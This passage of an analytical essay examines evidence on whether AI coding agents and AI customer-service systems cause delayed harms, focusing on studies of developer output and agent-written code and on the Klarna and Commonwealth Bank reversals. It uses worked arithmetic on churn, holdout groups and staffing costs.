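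Results from inside a company look better. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that included a management drive to double output with AI. By the end, using AI had raised a typical developer's output of code changes by an estimated 46%. The share of changes that colleagues later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. But the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so some faults may have gone unnoticed, and the researchers don't rule out a loss of quality.

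Their study also shows how much an estimate can depend on the method. The estimated effect of adoption, summarised as a single step, ranged from 14% to 42%. The two methods built for staggered adoption gave the smallest estimates, and neither was significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That is plausible, but a deployer who saw only one of the estimates would have been far too sure of it. Difference-in-differences can also produce larger errors. Sigerson and colleagues note that the methods that gave biased estimates at Pandora, sometimes with the wrong sign, included some that followed the same people over time.

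Higher complexity is a harm only if it makes later work harder, and an experiment can test that directly. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents sequences of three tasks from 50 real projects. The agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from code that human developers had written for the earlier tasks and once starting from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code.

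Most of that loss came from faults the agents had left behind. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests from earlier tasks. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task still needed doing, the agents did about as well on agent-written code as on human code, with an estimated difference of 2.7 points in favour of agent-written code (interval −0.5 to 6.1). This suggests that broken features matter more than untidy code, at least over two or three small changes. The typical human solution changed only 17 lines, so the experiment can't show how half a year of growing complexity affects a project, or how well people cope with it.

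## What the Klarna and Commonwealth Bank cases show

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, made two of the best-known reversals in AI customer service. Neither company appears to have published churn figures for customers who dealt with its AI agent, so outsiders can't apply the methods described above or conclude from these cases that AI service drives customers away. They can still check, date by date, what each company measured, claimed and later admitted.

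### Klarna's first month

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI agent, built on OpenAI's models, had been live for a month. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprints the announcement, and OpenAI lists the same results. The agent had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time workers. Customers resolved their problems in less than two minutes, down from 11. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction scores matched those of human workers. Klarna expected the agent to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

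The fall in repeat enquiries is the most useful of these figures because it bears on whether the agent solved customers' problems. But the list doesn't give the starting rate, how soon a customer had to return to be counted, or which chats Klarna compared. The choice of chats could explain the whole result. Suppose simple chats lead to repeat contact 15% of the time and hard ones 30%, whoever handles them. If two-thirds of chats are simple, the average is 20%. An agent that took only the simple chats would have a repeat rate of 15%, a quarter lower than the old average, even if it solved problems no better than the human workers did.

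The fall from 11 minutes to two may also be based on different kinds of chat. The 11-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with the 700 workers. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for roughly 2,600 people. Either the human workers handled three or four chats at once, or Klarna did not count every AI chat as work that a human would have done.

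Much of the fall in Klarna's customer service and operations costs came before the agent launched. Fintech Takes reports that these costs were $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. They fell by $47 million in 2023, compared with $37 million in 2024, the agent's first year.

### "Lower quality" and steady satisfaction

Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year while it worked on AI, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Fortune reported in December 2024 that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, won employees over by promising them part of any productivity gains in their pay, which gave the people running the service a personal reason to believe in the savings.

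In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had played too large a part in how Klarna organised the work, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. In *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, Ivanova (2025) describes the new human service as a pilot with two freelance workers, who could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A Klarna spokesperson told her that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would otherwise continue not to replace employees who left. In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks within two weeks.

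Later the same month, Klarna published its first-quarter results. CX Dive (2025), a trade publication, reports that service costs had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction in two years, and that Klarna described satisfaction as steady since the agent's launch. So within a few weeks Klarna had publicly said both that quality was lower and that satisfaction had not dropped.

Both statements could be true. Suppose 90% of contacts are simple and their average rating rises by 0.1 points, while the other 10% are hard and their average falls by 0.9. The overall average doesn't change, but the customers with the worst problems are much less happy. The survey may also miss some of these customers. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, the company asks customers about resolution and satisfaction after they deal with first-line support by phone or chat, while specialist teams handle the more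 serious complaints.

Siemiatkowski gave no figure for the loss of quality, so nobody outside Klarna can tell which measure would have revealed it first. The best candidates are resolution and satisfaction for each type of problem, with escalated customers reported separately. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the agent in 2024, wrote that it repeated Klarna's documents accurately and passed him to a human quickly. If that was typical, the agent did little harm by itself, and any loss of quality probably occurred after escalation, when customers needed an experienced person.

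Klarna's public figures would not have helped to detect slow harms, because they may have been 15 months old. In May 2025 a spokesperson said that the agent handled two-thirds of enquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. The 82% matches the first month's fall from 11 minutes to two, and the other two figures also match that month's.

By September 2025, Siemiatkowski was talking about cuts to marketing and software suppliers as well as customer service. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) quotes him as saying that Klarna "probably over indexed" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting its course.

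### Retention in Klarna's later results

Klarna kept its agent. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that it did the work of 853 full-time workers and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). The annual report, which the board signed in February 2026, describes the agent as available around the clock in more than 25 markets, with a human available to customers whose problem it can't solve.

The same report's section on consumers describes monthly analyses of complaints and the two survey measures, but gives no results for any of them. Klarna's press release for the second quarter of 2026 (Klarna, 2026) has no churn or retention figure either. It reports that active customers grew by 9 million in a year to 120 million. PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) puts the number at 122 million in the third quarter.

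Klarna's customer total can grow with almost any rate of departure. It had 111 million customers in mid-2025, and the total would reach 120 million a year later if 10% (11 million) left and 20 million joined, or if 20% (22 million) left and 31 million joined. The total is also slow to reflect departures, because Klarna counts everyone who has used it in the past 12 months. Someone who stopped using Klarna after a bad chat in March 2024 would have stayed in the count until about March 2025.

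Annual growth slowed from 32% in the third quarter of 2025 to 7% in the same quarter of 2026. But the agent had also been in place during the fast growth. The number of new customers depends heavily on where people can pay with Klarna, and Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that Klarna's network of shops grew by 59% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

The cost figures are no easier to interpret. The table shows each quarter's spending on customer service and operations per active customer.

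| Quarter | Active customers | Service and operations | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 86 million | $42 million | $0.49 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 111 million | $51 million | $0.46 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 114 million | $50 million | $0.44 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 120 million | $58 million | $0.48 |

Total spending rose while Siemiatkowski was reporting savings, but until late 2025 it rose more slowly than the number of customers. Spending per customer then rose, which might reflect more human service. Klarna's newer products, such as its payment card and paid memberships, might also explain the increase because they give people more to ask about.

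Profits can't show whether the agent is driving customers away, because Klarna could lose many customers to bad service and still make money from the agent. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna's margin after processing, credit losses and funding was $446 million, or about $15 per customer at an annual rate. The $40 million that Klarna expected to gain from the agent in 2024 is about $1.50 per chat. If each lost customer costs Klarna three years of margin, or $45, the agent breaks even when one chat in 30 drives a customer away. If one in 100 did, Klarna would lose about 276,000 customers a year at the first month's chat volume. That loss wouldn't be noticeable in a customer total that grew by 28 million in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

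Klarna could have answered the question cheaply, and may have done so in private. It had about 3.45 million chats in the first month. If it had randomly selected 1% of customers as they started a chat and kept them on human service, the holdout would have reached up to 138,000 people after four months. If 10% of them normally left within six months, as in the earlier sample-size example, that would be enough to detect a rise in churn of a quarter of a percentage point. At a saving of $1.50 per chat, Klarna would have given up about $200,000 on these customers' first chats.

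### Commonwealth Bank's 45 roles

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank linked 45 of them to a new AI voice system on its enquiries line. The system sorted incoming calls, and a spokesman quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) said it also automated simple queries. The bank argued that the system had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

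The Finance Sector Union disagreed and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. It told members to expect a hearing on 25 August. On 21 August, news outlets reported that the bank had reversed its decision. The bank said its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). It also apologised to the workers and let them choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank, or leave.

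The bank admitted less than the union alleged.

| Question | What the bank said | What the union said |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank need the 45 roles? | No in July, yes in August | Yes |
| What happened to calls? | The voice system had cut them by about 2,000 a week | They were rising |
| Were workers under more pressure? | It reportedly conceded that workloads had increased | Managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones |

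The bank confirmed to Information Age that its decision on the roles was incorrect. The Finance Sector Union gives its version of events in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The concession about workloads is second-hand, from *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarises a report in the Australian Financial Review. The bank does not admit in any of these accounts that the voice system increased calls or that customers left.

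The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. Suppose human workers took 50,000 calls a week before the launch, and rising demand would have brought that to 53,000 without the voice system. If the system handled 2,000 of those calls, workers would still have taken 51,000, or 1,000 more than before. The bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls would then be a sound estimate of the system's effect, but a poor guide to how many workers the bank needed.

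Even if the figure is accurate, 2,000 fewer calls a week do little to justify cutting 45 roles. At ten minutes each, those calls would take about 333 hours, or the work of nine people on a 38-hour week. They would have to average 51 minutes each to occupy 45 people. The system might also have shortened the remaining calls by sorting them better, but the bank would have needed to show that saving too.

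The total time human workers spent on calls, along with waiting times and overtime, would have revealed the mistake sooner. A call centre can have all three figures within days. The bank's error was a staffing forecast that a few weeks of ordinary workload data could have tested, rather than a slow harm that nobody could have seen in July.

If calls were rising and managers were short of staff, some customers probably waited longer. But the reports contain no data on waiting times, complaints or account closures, so they don't show whether customers were harmed.

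### Keeping the capacity to reverse

Commonwealth Bank could reverse quickly because it had not yet lost the workers. The plan and the reversal were only weeks apart, so it could offer them their jobs back instead of recruiting new staff. The quick reversal owed more to the union's challenge than to any safeguard in the bank's plan. Even so, The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, said the damage was already done for workers who had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills.

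Klarna still had more people handling customer service than its image suggested. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that in May 2025 the company still used a few thousand workers employed by outside firms. Siemiatkowski hoped that the freelance pilot would eventually replace them. Klarna could therefore promise access to a human without first rebuilding a workforce.

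Klarna may have lost experience. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had laid off service workers with institutional knowledge. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* reports Siemiatkowski's account that Klarna's own headcount fell from 5,527 in 2022 to about 2,907 in 2025 because it didn't replace people who left. The two accounts may describe different groups, since Klarna outsources its customer service. But a company that shrinks by not replacing people can't choose who leaves, and the best workers may find new jobs first.

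Cutting before the evidence arrives saves wages for a few months and makes a mistake much more expensive. Suppose keeping 45 workers for another six months costs $1.8 million, and rebuilding the team after a mistaken cut costs $3.6 million in recruitment, training, overtime and customers lost to long waits. If *p* is the chance that the cut is a mistake, waiting is cheaper when

$3.6 million × *p* > $1.8 million × (1 − *p*)

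The left side is the expected cost of cutting too soon, and the right side is the expected cost of paying people the company turns out not to need. They are equal when *p* is one third. A company that knows only its handle time and containment will often be less sure than that about how many people it needs.

Normal turnover makes it less expensive to wait before dismissing staff. Klarna's headcount fell by about 19% a year, and at that pace a team of 45 would lose four or five people in six months without any dismissals. The company can move others to work it already wants done, such as auditing transcripts or calling customers who went silent, and bring them back if waiting times rise. A contract with an outside firm can provide reserve staff, as long as they still know the products.

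The company should also keep some workers who handle every type of problem, including those the agent now handles. If human workers see only escalated cases for a year, they may get slower at the simple ones, and new recruits never learn them. The company needs workers who can handle both to run a fair holdout or bring back the old service for a random group, so dismissing them too early makes a mistake harder to detect and fix.

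### Deployments with published outcomes

Companies rarely publish figures that would answer the question Klarna left open. Two of the trials described earlier did report delayed outcomes, and the results held up in both. These were the vendor's own trial of the sales agent Javo in 2026 and the 2025 recruitment experiment in the Philippines, and neither covered ordinary customer service.

Still, both cases show that a company can publish results that would let outsiders notice a harm. Klarna would need to report repeat contacts and lapsed customers for a group of customers with the agent and a similar group without it. Commonwealth Bank would need to report waiting times and workload before and after the launch, though outsiders could learn little from those figures about whether customers left.

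The evidence from other well-known failures has the same gap as Klarna's. Ivanova mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy and cost the airline $880, and McDonald's, which ended a three-year trial of AI at its drive-throughs after errors such as an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. These cases show that the systems made mistakes, but not how often they did, how often human staff do, or how many customers went elsewhere.

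### Why reversals make the news

A company that drops a bold plan makes a better news story than one whose agent keeps working tolerably well, so news coverage can greatly overstate how common reversals are. Suppose 1,000 companies introduce service agents and 50 of them later reverse. If journalists cover 40% of the reversals and 1% of the uneventful deployments, readers see 20 stories about reversals and nine or ten about the others. About two-thirds of the stories would describe a reversal, although only 5% of the companies had one.

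Klarna's case was especially newsworthy because the company had promised so much. According to The Star, its 2024 announcement made shares in Teleperformance, a call-centre company, fall sharply. Klarna's later hiring of two freelancers drew attention mainly because of that announcement, and a company that had introduced the same agent quietly could have made the same hires without anyone noticing. Commonwealth Bank's dispute became public because a union challenged the bank's plan before a tribunal. A firm without a union might have cancelled the same plan in an internal meeting.

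Reports also tend to become more certain as they spread. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* describes Klarna as "scrambling to rehire humans after customer backlash", but Siemiatkowski had spoken of lower quality, not of customers leaving, and the pilot had two workers. The Market Online's *'Not redundant'* (2025) states as fact the union's claim that calls to Commonwealth Bank increased. Ivanova's article sets Klarna beside an IBM survey in which chief executives said only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return, but a project can miss its financial target without driving customers away.

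Selection can also hide slow harms. Companies choose which results to announce, usually soon after launch, as Klarna did after one month. A company that loses customers gradually over two years may never connect the loss to its agent, in which case the harm goes unreported. A deployer therefore can't estimate how common slow harms are by counting news stories, even if every story is accurate.
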